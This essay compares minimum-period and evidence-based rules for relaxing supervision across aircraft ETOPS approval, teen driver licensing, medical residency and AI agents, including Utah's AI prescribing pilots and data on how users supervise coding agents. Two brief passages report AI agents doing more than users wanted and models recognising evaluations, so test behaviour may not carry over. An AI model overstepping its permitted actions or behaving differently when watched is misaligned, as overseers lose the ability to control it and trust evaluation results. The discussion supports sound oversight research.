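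Boeing had to review problems on its earlier aircraft and show how it had prevented them on the 777. Each type of engine, with its surrounding equipment, had to be tested for 3,000 simulated flights. Boeing also had to fly a complete aircraft on 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. The FAA considered the review of earlier problems so important that its 2003 proposal excluded manufacturers with no previous airliners from this route to approval.

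European regulators were more cautious. Norris, reporting for FlightGlobal on the first 777 delivery, wrote that they would initially allow no more than 120 minutes and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before giving the version with General Electric engines 180 minutes. The FAA later approved the longer 777-300 for 180 minutes without a waiting period. Boeing (1998) announced that this approval came on the same day as the aircraft's basic certification, a first for any manufacturer.

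The 3,000-flight engine tests were good but missed some faults. The FAA's review found that more inspection and analysis could have revealed most of the engine failures that occurred early in the 777's service. The engine makers had taken the engines apart after the tests and had recorded some of the damage that later caused shutdowns or diversions. In response, the FAA proposed a mandatory and more thorough inspection.

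Another gap in the aircraft test was that only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more. Short flights are an efficient way to test takeoffs, when most shutdowns occur, but they may not reveal faults that develop during a long, cold cruise, such as trapped water freezing. The FAA therefore proposed to concentrate future tests on long flights to varied airports. A manufacturer can fit many takeoffs into a few months, but it can't shorten a test of how ten hours at altitude affects an engine.

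The 2003 proposal also moved part of the old exposure condition to after approval. Manufacturers would have to report and resolve problems during the first 250,000 engine-hours of service, the amount an aircraft had once needed before its first approval.

Airlines could avoid waiting too. According to FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), most approvals after the late 1980s used an accelerated method. The airline applies six months before it wants to start and shows that its maintenance, training and flight planning processes work, sometimes by practising them on another type of aircraft. The FAA checks each process at a "review gate", and the checks normally continue for at least six months after the flights begin. The older route remains available to airlines, and also for aircraft designs, where FAA's *Appendix K* keeps the 250,000 engine-hours as one of three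 methods.

### Young drivers

US states began adopting graduated driver licensing in 1996. New drivers first practise under supervision, then drive alone with restrictions, such as a ban on late-night driving, and finally receive a full licence. The first stage usually combines a minimum holding period, a number of supervised hours and a test, as it does in California.

Learner drivers have few crashes while someone supervises them. *Learning to Drive Safely* reports that their crash rate is highest when they first get a licence, then falls rapidly for about six months and more slowly after that. A clean record as a learner is therefore weak evidence of how safely someone will drive alone, just as a test car's record with a safety driver is weak evidence of how safely the car will drive without one. For this reason, graduated licensing limits the most dangerous kinds of driving during the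 first months of driving alone.

Evaluations have found that these programmes reduce crash risk among the youngest drivers by 20 to 40 percent, according to *National Teen Driver Safety Week* (2014) from the CDC, the US public health agency. But part of this reduction comes from teenagers driving less or getting their licences later. A 2011 national study by Scott Masten and colleagues compared fatal crashes in states with strong, weak and no programmes. Strong programmes were associated with 26 percent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12 percent more among 18-year-olds, with no clear difference across ages 16 to 19 combined.

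One possible reason is that most states' rules stop applying at 18. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* discusses the suggestion that some teenagers wait until then to avoid the requirements. They would be older when they started driving alone, but might have had less practice.

The effect of the holding period is harder to measure, because governments usually change several rules together. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* cites research that found lower crash rates in states with longer permit periods, but those states also required driver training. In *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018) linked licensing and police records to see whether the crash trend changed after the Australian state of Queensland extended its learner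 period in 2007. But Queensland also introduced 100 hours of supervised practice and new limits on passengers, powerful cars and phones, so even a clear drop in crashes could not show how much the extra time had contributed.

A longer permit period also makes drivers older when they start driving alone. Older teenagers are somewhat safer when they begin, as *Factors Influencing Learner Permit Duration* notes, presumably because they are more mature or because more cautious people choose to wait. A simple comparison of short and long permit periods therefore mixes the effects of practice and age.

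Sweden's 1993 reform came closer to separating the effects of age and practice. It lowered the age for supervised practice from 17½ to 16 but kept the licensing age at 18. Nils Petter Gregersen and colleagues found that people who started early practised for nearly 120 hours on average, compared with fewer than 50 hours before the change. Their crash risk after getting a licence was about 40 percent lower. Greater age cannot explain the difference because everyone still had to wait until 18, but families who chose to start early may have been more careful in other ways.

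Norway made a similar change soon afterwards, but its learners practised only a little more, and researchers found no clear reduction in crashes. The two results suggest that extra time helps mainly when learners use it to practise.

### Doctors in training

Doctors have traditionally advanced by time served. In the United States, residency, the supervised training that follows medical school, takes three years in internal medicine and five in general surgery. Residents must also satisfy their supervisors and usually take examinations, but a resident who masters the work early normally stays for the full term. In competence-based training, trainees instead advance when they meet a fixed standard, however long that takes.

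A doctor may be ready to treat pneumonia alone but not to lead a resuscitation, so a single decision that the doctor is competent would be too crude. In 2005, the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors entrust trainees with one activity at a time. A trainee first observes the activity, then performs it with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, and then alone. At the last level, the trainee supervises others. A resident can be at different levels for different activities.

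This resembles the way California approves driverless cars for particular roads, weather and hours. It also takes into account whether a supervisor sees the trainee recognise their own limits and ask for help, which an examination does not show.

Good evidence supports training to a standard in individual procedures. In a study published in 2009, Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues had residents at a Chicago hospital practise inserting catheters into large veins on a simulator until each one met a minimum score. After these residents began work in an intensive care unit, its rate of catheter infections fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The rate was about 5 in a similar unit at the same hospital whose residents had not had the training. The researchers did not assign patients or units at random, but the difference was large.

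Evidence on the length of whole programmes is weaker. In the early 1970s, about a quarter of US medical schools offered a three-year degree. Their graduates generally performed about as well as four-year graduates, but most of the schools later returned to four years, partly because students and teachers found the pace exhausting. The schools saved much of the time by cutting holidays, so the results are better evidence about fitting training into fewer years than about reducing the amount of training.

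The University of Toronto began a competence-based programme in orthopaedic surgery in 2009, in which residents advanced by passing assessments in separate modules. Some finished in four years instead of five. Canada began adopting competence-based training across its specialties in 2017, but most residents still finish in about the usual time. Hospitals depend on residents to staff their wards, so they cannot easily plan for people who may leave a year early. Frequent assessment also takes a lot of senior doctors' time.

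### What a minimum period adds, and what it costs

A minimum period can protect against a lucky result. Suppose the engines on a type of aircraft shut down at a rate of 0.04 per 1,000 engine-hours, twice the 180-minute limit, and the worldwide fleet flies 20,000 engine-hours a month. The fleet would have a 45 percent chance of getting through one month without a shutdown, but only about a 4 percent chance of meeting the limit over a year. The current US regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, uses a 12-month rolling average for this rate, so one month without a shutdown is not enough to qualify an engine.

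Most of this protection comes from the extra flying. A fleet 12 times larger would produce a year's evidence in a month. But a month of flying in June, however large the fleet, includes no northern winter and may not include heavy maintenance. A minimum period makes sense when something important happens only with time, such as a change of season, gradual wear or the slow forgetting of an emergency procedure. The period should be long enough to include that event, and the regulator should check that the event occurred.

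Waiting is also a greater burden for those who are ready early. A surgeon who could finish in four years spends a fifth year in training that someone else may need more. An airline may have to fly a longer route or use a bigger aircraft while it completes the required months. People may also avoid the waiting period altogether, as some American teenagers may do by delaying their licences until 18.

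Supervisors may also promote people mainly because they have completed the minimum period. A supervisor who fails a resident at the end of the fifth year needs strong evidence and may face a dispute, while one who lets the resident finish doesn't have to explain the decision. ETOPS partly avoided this problem because an airline with 12 months of experience still needed engines with a worldwide record of reliability, and the FAA still had to review the airline's own operation.

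### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

A doctor's skills change little from one day to the next, but a car company can replace its driving software overnight, and the new version may handle a familiar junction differently. ETOPS is therefore a better model for software than medical training or driver licensing, because the FAA approves a particular combination of aircraft and engine in a documented configuration. A record earned with one engine does not automatically cover another. For software, the regulator would also need to decide which updates are large enough to require new evidence.

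A fault in driving software may also affect every car that runs it, as the Trent 1000 fault affected many engines, whereas one young driver's tendency to misjudge left turns does not spread to all other drivers. But a fleet can pool its experience and send a correction to every car, while each teenager has to learn separately. Regulators can therefore judge a common design on far more evidence than any individual driver could provide, but they take a larger risk when they approve it.

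Shared faults also undermine the calculation behind the ETOPS limits. At the 180-minute limit, independent failures would stop both engines about 2.4 times per billion hours. If 1 percent of shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the rate would be about 400. In 2003, the FAA named common causes, one failure leading to another, and running out of fuel as the biggest threats to long flights. An Eastern Airlines jet had nearly lost all three engines because of the same maintenance error on each. One of the FAA's remedies was to stop the same person from servicing more than one engine at a time. For the same reason, a second computer running identical software offers little protection against a mistake in that software.

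Finally, a machine does not mature with age. Making a teenager wait to drive may help partly because the teenager grows up in the meantime, even without any driving. A robotaxi parked for a year gains nothing comparable, and its tyres and sensors may get worse. Developers can improve its software during that year, but then the reason to expect better driving is the improved software, which they can test directly.

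The people who work with the machine do learn with time, however. The FAA's 12-month requirement gave an airline's mechanics, pilots and dispatchers experience with the aircraft, while the 250,000 engine-hours tested the engines. When a robotaxi company enters a new city, its mechanics, remote assistants and emergency contacts also need to learn their work, so a minimum period could be reasonable even if the cars have already driven millions of miles elsewhere. As with the accelerated ETOPS method, the company could shorten it by showing that its staff already have the experience the period is meant to provide.

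## How is supervision of AI agents being reduced?

A software agent completes a task through many small actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. A person can approve each action, approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, watch and interrupt, or review the results afterwards. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete duplicate records from its customer database. An employee could confirm every deletion, approve the agent's rules for recognising duplicates, watch the deletions and stop the agent if something looked wrong, or check the database the next day.

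Each arrangement misses different mistakes. Approving every deletion protects each record only if the employee keeps reading carefully through hundreds of requests. Approving the plan takes less of her time, but doesn't help if the agent departs from the plan or the plan's rules fail on an unusual record. If she relies on interrupting the agent, it may delete a thousand records before she reacts. A review the next day suits only work that the company can undo, for example by restoring a backup.

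The clearest written rules for moving between these arrangements come from medicine. Through its "regulatory sandbox", Utah waives a rule for one company for a limited time so that the company can test a product. Several companies have used the sandbox to let AI systems prescribe medicines or renew prescriptions. At first, doctors approve every prescription before it is issued. In later stages, they check prescriptions after they are issued. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule".

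### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health, a New York company, launched a one-year pilot of AI acne prescribing in Utah in October 2026. Its app photographs the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates how severe the acne is (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The AI can then prescribe a topical treatment without a doctor, but it must refer severe or complex cases to one.

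In Utah's pilot of an AI that issues initial prescriptions, doctors approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before a pharmacy receives it. From then until the 500th, the AI issues prescriptions and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a weekly sample, while the state's FAQ describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly audits of at least 10 percent in the third.

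The numbers 100 and 500 alone would be exposure triggers, but the state has added performance conditions. In the first stage, two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply for the next stage only if the AI agrees with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and misses no "hard stops", which are fixed rules that make the software block a patient or refer them to a doctor, such as when the patient is under 18 or pregnant. The FAQ requires this record "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 prescriptions. The state may keep the company in that stage longer than the news reports suggest.

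Errors can stop or reverse the company's progress. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

### What 100 prescriptions can show

If doctors find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the rule of three shows only that the error rate is probably below about 3 percent. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to 0.6 percent.

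The state's 95 percent standard is looser because it allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 10 percent. If the state applied the standard to 100 cases, an AI that disagreed with doctors 8 percent of the time would have an 18 percent chance of passing, and one that disagreed 3 percent of the time would have a 92 percent chance.

This may be acceptable for mild acne, since most mistakes would probably lead to irritated skin or a cream that doesn't work. The state says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher, and has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot.

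The rule about hard stops is stricter but harder to test. A hard stop matters only when an applicant should not get a prescription. If that is true of one applicant in 20, the software would face about five such cases among 100 applicants, and handling all five correctly would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. Even if it handled every such case correctly among 500 applicants, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11 percent. The company could learn much more by testing the software on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

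The final stage provides little protection against uncommon errors. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a month and one in 100 was wrong, a 10 percent sample would include a wrong one in only about 18 percent of months. Doctors must also review any reported adverse event or clinical disagreement immediately, but this helps only if a patient or pharmacist notices the problem.

### The earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions

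Doctronic, another company in the sandbox, has used AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. Patients pay $4 and choose from about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic's rules come from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

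The system first verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the old label or bottle. It then checks prescription records for a newer dose or schedule and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The system approves the renewal if it fits medical guidelines, but a physician decides if the case is complicated or the information conflicts.

Doctronic's original schedule had the same three stages as Nolla's, but with larger numbers and vaguer conditions:

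| | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve everything in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
| Doctors review everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th prescription |
| Doctors review a sample | 5 to 10 percent a month | At least 10 percent a month |
| Results needed to leave the first stage | Benchmarks without numbers | At least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops |

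The agreement lists benchmarks such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it does not set a minimum rate. The state also had to approve the move to the second stage, but it published no number for that decision either. The only numerical requirement was therefore a patient count of 250.

One benchmark could also encourage companies to make their systems less cautious, because it measures the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without changes. According to the state's FAQ, companies must treat referral to a human as a sign that the system is working correctly, and should gain nothing by referring fewer cases. Setting a maximum rate of wrong approvals would support that policy better than requiring a high approval rate.

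Utah later changed the first condition so that each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately before the AI can renew that group without advance approval. This is a big improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread over about 190 medicines would average only 1.3 each, and the AI could have stopped needing advance approval without ever handling some of the medicines.

The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine classes. If the new groups follow these classes, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance, 250 for each class. This will still provide little evidence on individual medicines. The cardiovascular class, for example, has more than 30 medicines, so 250 renewals would include each one fewer than nine times on average. The state also removed two medicines from the list, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

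### The dispute over Doctronic's record

After about three months, Doctronic was still in the first stage, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where doctors had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

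In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter to the state. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of AI Policy, 2026). Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the members wanted to halt the pilot because renewed medicines can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The head of the board said that he and his colleagues first learned of the pilot from the news.

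The state refused to suspend the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state found that Doctronic was "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that physicians oversaw the current stage. That was a reasonable answer for the patients Doctronic was serving in April, but a weaker one for the next stage, because a physician would no longer be able to stop a wrong renewal before the pharmacy received it.

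In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic said that its system agreed with doctors 97 percent of the time and had caused no adverse events. But reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in each case both physicians disagreed with the AI.

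Calculating an error rate from the number 13 requires knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. The rate would be about 0.6 percent if they reviewed all 2,317 requests, and more than 2 percent if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed.

Even so, the 13 cases show a weakness in relying on an agreement rate. Doctronic's reported 97 percent would pass the 95 percent standard that Utah set for Nolla, but a harmless difference of opinion lowers that rate as much as a dangerous renewal does. A better rule would set a separate, much lower limit for disagreements that could seriously harm a patient, and would count wrong approvals separately from wrong refusals. Doctronic already has to report its agreement rates for approvals and refusals separately, so the state could apply such a rule without much extra work.

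The figures also came mainly from the company. Utah says in its FAQ that it verifies key figures, but according to Nonalgorithmic, the state was only beginning to review Doctronic's figures in October, with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. The original 12-month agreement was due to expire that month. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as running in November, so the state had presumably extended the agreement. The independent review seems to have started too late to contribute much to that decision.

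### What agreement with doctors leaves out

An AI and a doctor can agree and both be wrong, especially if they see the same incomplete information. According to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article discussed by Nonalgorithmic, public documents do not show that Doctronic can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some medicines on its list, including the thyroid medicine levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. The system asks patients about such tests, but a patient may misremember a result or not know that a test is overdue. A doctor who reviews only the patient's answers could make the same mistake as the AI.

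The usual process may catch some of these problems because a patient talks to a doctor who knows them. Alan Smith, the physician who chairs Utah's medical board, said when he sees a patient after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. To test whether the AI misses such changes, the state could arrange ordinary appointments for a random sample of Doctronic's patients and compare the doctors' decisions with the AI's. This would cost far more than asking physicians to review the AI's records, but it would provide better evidence.

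After the first stage, pharmacists are the last people who can stop a renewal. Doctronic must tell them that an AI produced the renewal, and they can refer it to one of the company's physicians. This safeguard is useful against obvious drug interactions, but less useful against overdue blood tests if the pharmacist cannot see the patient's records either.

A physician's name also appears on every renewal, but the physician has not necessarily examined it. The agreement protects the named physician from some disciplinary action for relying on the AI, as long as that physician does not deal directly with the patient. Patients can still sue over an error, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, but neither provides supervision that could prevent the error.

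Doctronic also plans to use another language model to review every patient interaction. This model can check far more conversations than doctors can and flag suspicious ones for them. But if both models are wrong about a drug in the same way, the second won't flag the first one's mistake. The doctors should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

### How users supervise coding agents

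For most software agents, no government sets a schedule for reducing supervision, so users decide when to reduce it. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using data from Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs many kinds of commands, but users can let it proceed without asking.

Newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

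According to Anthropic, beginners have less reason to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This explanation is plausible, and it means automatic approval doesn't necessarily leave the agent unsupervised. However, the number of interruptions does not show whether users stopped the agent at the right times or how many serious mistakes they missed. The experienced group may also contain fewer people who distrust the agent, because those people are more likely to stop using it.

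Users also let the agent work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was fairly smooth across new model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only reason. Users may have learned to give the agent larger tasks or come to trust it more.

Many users therefore seem to follow an informal exposure trigger, giving the agent more freedom after they have used it for a while. Their experience is some evidence of its reliability, but few users keep a record of its errors. A programmer who has had 700 good sessions with small changes has also learned little about how the agent would handle a company's payment system.

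Requiring approval for every action also has problems. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests. The agent may have been right nearly every time, but people also pay less attention when they rarely need to refuse, and a user who approves requests without checking them provides little more protection than the automatic setting.

Anthropic instead has another AI model decide which actions are safe enough to proceed. In its tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. That may be much safer than turning off all checks, but not necessarily safer than having a careful person read every request. To choose between the system and human review, a company would need to test how many of the same harmful actions its employees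 would approve on a normal working day.

### When agents write faster than people can review

Before adding code to a shared program, programmers usually submit it as a proposed change, called a pull request, which a colleague reads and either accepts or sends back for corrections. This review matters more when programmers let an agent write code without approving each step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid did not rise.

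A stable share of reverted changes is encouraging evidence about quality, but the total number of faulty changes still rises as a team makes more changes. For example, if a team reverts 2 percent of its changes and goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000, its monthly reverts rise from 20 to 40. If each faulty change causes the same harm, the total harm doubles.

Human reviewers also have more to read. Suppose each developer reviews five pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes on each, for a total of two and a half hours. If the number of requests doubles, each developer could spend five hours a week on reviews or cut the time per request to 15 minutes. The company could also let AI do some of the reviewing, or stop reviewing minor changes. Every option except spending more hours reduces human oversight of the changes, even if nobody formally decided to reduce it.

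The share of reverted changes would be a poor performance trigger by itself, because it counts only problems that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the whole change. A programmer might instead fix a fault with a new pull request, and a security weakness could go unnoticed for years. Less careful reviews might even reduce how many faults people find soon enough to revert. A company could get better evidence by having experts examine a random sample of accepted changes in detail and counting the serious faults that the first reviewers missed.

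### Proposals to tie permissions to a record

Several recent proposals would link an agent's freedom to evidence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each defined by the user's role. The user is first an operator who directs the work, then a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who is needed only for certain decisions, and finally an observer who can monitor the agent and stop it in an emergency.

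"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work in a particular environment. Evaluators could measure how much help the agent needs from a user to reach a chosen level of accuracy. An agent that needed frequent advice would get a lower level than one that needed none. This is more informative than testing the agent alone, since it also tests the kind of supervision that would remain. But someone must still choose the required accuracy for each use, and a test with attentive users may exaggerate how much help busy users would provide.

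The laboratory framework *Safe-SDL* comes closer to a numerical threshold, typically requiring hundreds of incident-free operations. Three hundred would suggest an incident rate of at most about 1 percent. That could be acceptable for measuring the acidity of a liquid, but not for mixing chemicals that can explode.

Utah's rules for Nolla contain most of what a proposal to reduce supervision needs: a measure of agreement, a separate rule for dangerous cases, approval by someone outside the company, and a way to restore supervision. Their main weakness is that they allow a large reduction in supervision based on a single agreement rate and a small sample. They also apply to one narrow task, whereas a general office agent might read a calendar, send an invoice and delete an account on the same morning.

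For such an agent, permissions could depend on the type of action, much as ten Cate proposed that doctors trust trainees with one activity at a time. A company might let the agent read files from the start, send routine emails once it has drafted 300 that an employee would have sent unchanged, and transfer money only with approval. A single score for the whole agent would make this harder, because several wrong payments could go unnoticed among thousands of correctly read files.

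### Does the record still apply to the next model?

AI developers often replace their models within months, and a new model may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Under its agreement, Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in its AI's training and to update the AI's safety settings as medical evidence changes, even during the pilot. However, the schedule counts patients across all versions of the AI. A version that had handled only the last 20 of the first 250 patients could therefore complete the first stage.

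The state could require the company to report results for each version and repeat the first stage after a major update. But restarting the count after every small correction would discourage the company from fixing faults.

A good record on one task may not apply to a different task either. In its application to Utah, Doctronic cited a study, co-written by its chief executive, in which its AI and human clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care consultations but on the main diagnosis in only 81 percent. The study suggests that the AI can handle many common complaints. But urgent care usually concerns a new problem, while renewing a prescription may depend on noticing that a long-term treatment is no longer suitable.

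Some errors also take longer to appear than the schedule allows. Doctronic can renew a prescription for up to 90 days, and a patient who takes the wrong dose may not become ill until near the end of that time. If the system reaches its 250th patient within a month, doctors will have compared its decisions with their own, but they will know little about what happened to the patients. A minimum waiting period would provide evidence about those outcomes that reviewing more prescriptions could not.

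The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that some models write that they recognise tests. Good behaviour in an evaluation may therefore not continue in ordinary work.

The best reply to these doubts is that software is much easier to test than a car. A company needs millions of miles of robotaxi driving to gather evidence about rare crashes, but it can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. It can also log each action, give two versions the same task and restore the test system after a mistake. A company needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent makes fewer than one error per 1,000 cases. Collecting them would take almost a year at the rate Doctronic received requests in its first nine months, but could take a day with simulated patients.

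Logs can also make it easier to replace a model. Doctronic must record every decision point, so before releasing a new version, it could run that version on old requests and compare the results with the doctors' decisions. A car company can test new software on last year's traffic only in simulation.

Running the same 100 cases 30 times shows whether the agent is consistent, but it is not equivalent to testing 3,000 different cases. Testing on old conversations is also limited, because if the new version asks a patient a question that the old one never asked, the log won't contain the patient's answer. A simulated patient can supply one, but it may not be realistic.

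Someone also has to decide which results are correct. If a physician needs five minutes to judge each prescription, 3,000 cases take 250 hours, or 500 hours if two physicians check each one. For some programming tasks, an automatic test can check the results with almost no human effort. For medical decisions and other work that depends on judgment, the shortage of qualified reviewers limits how quickly a company can gather trustworthy evidence, no matter how many cases the software can complete.
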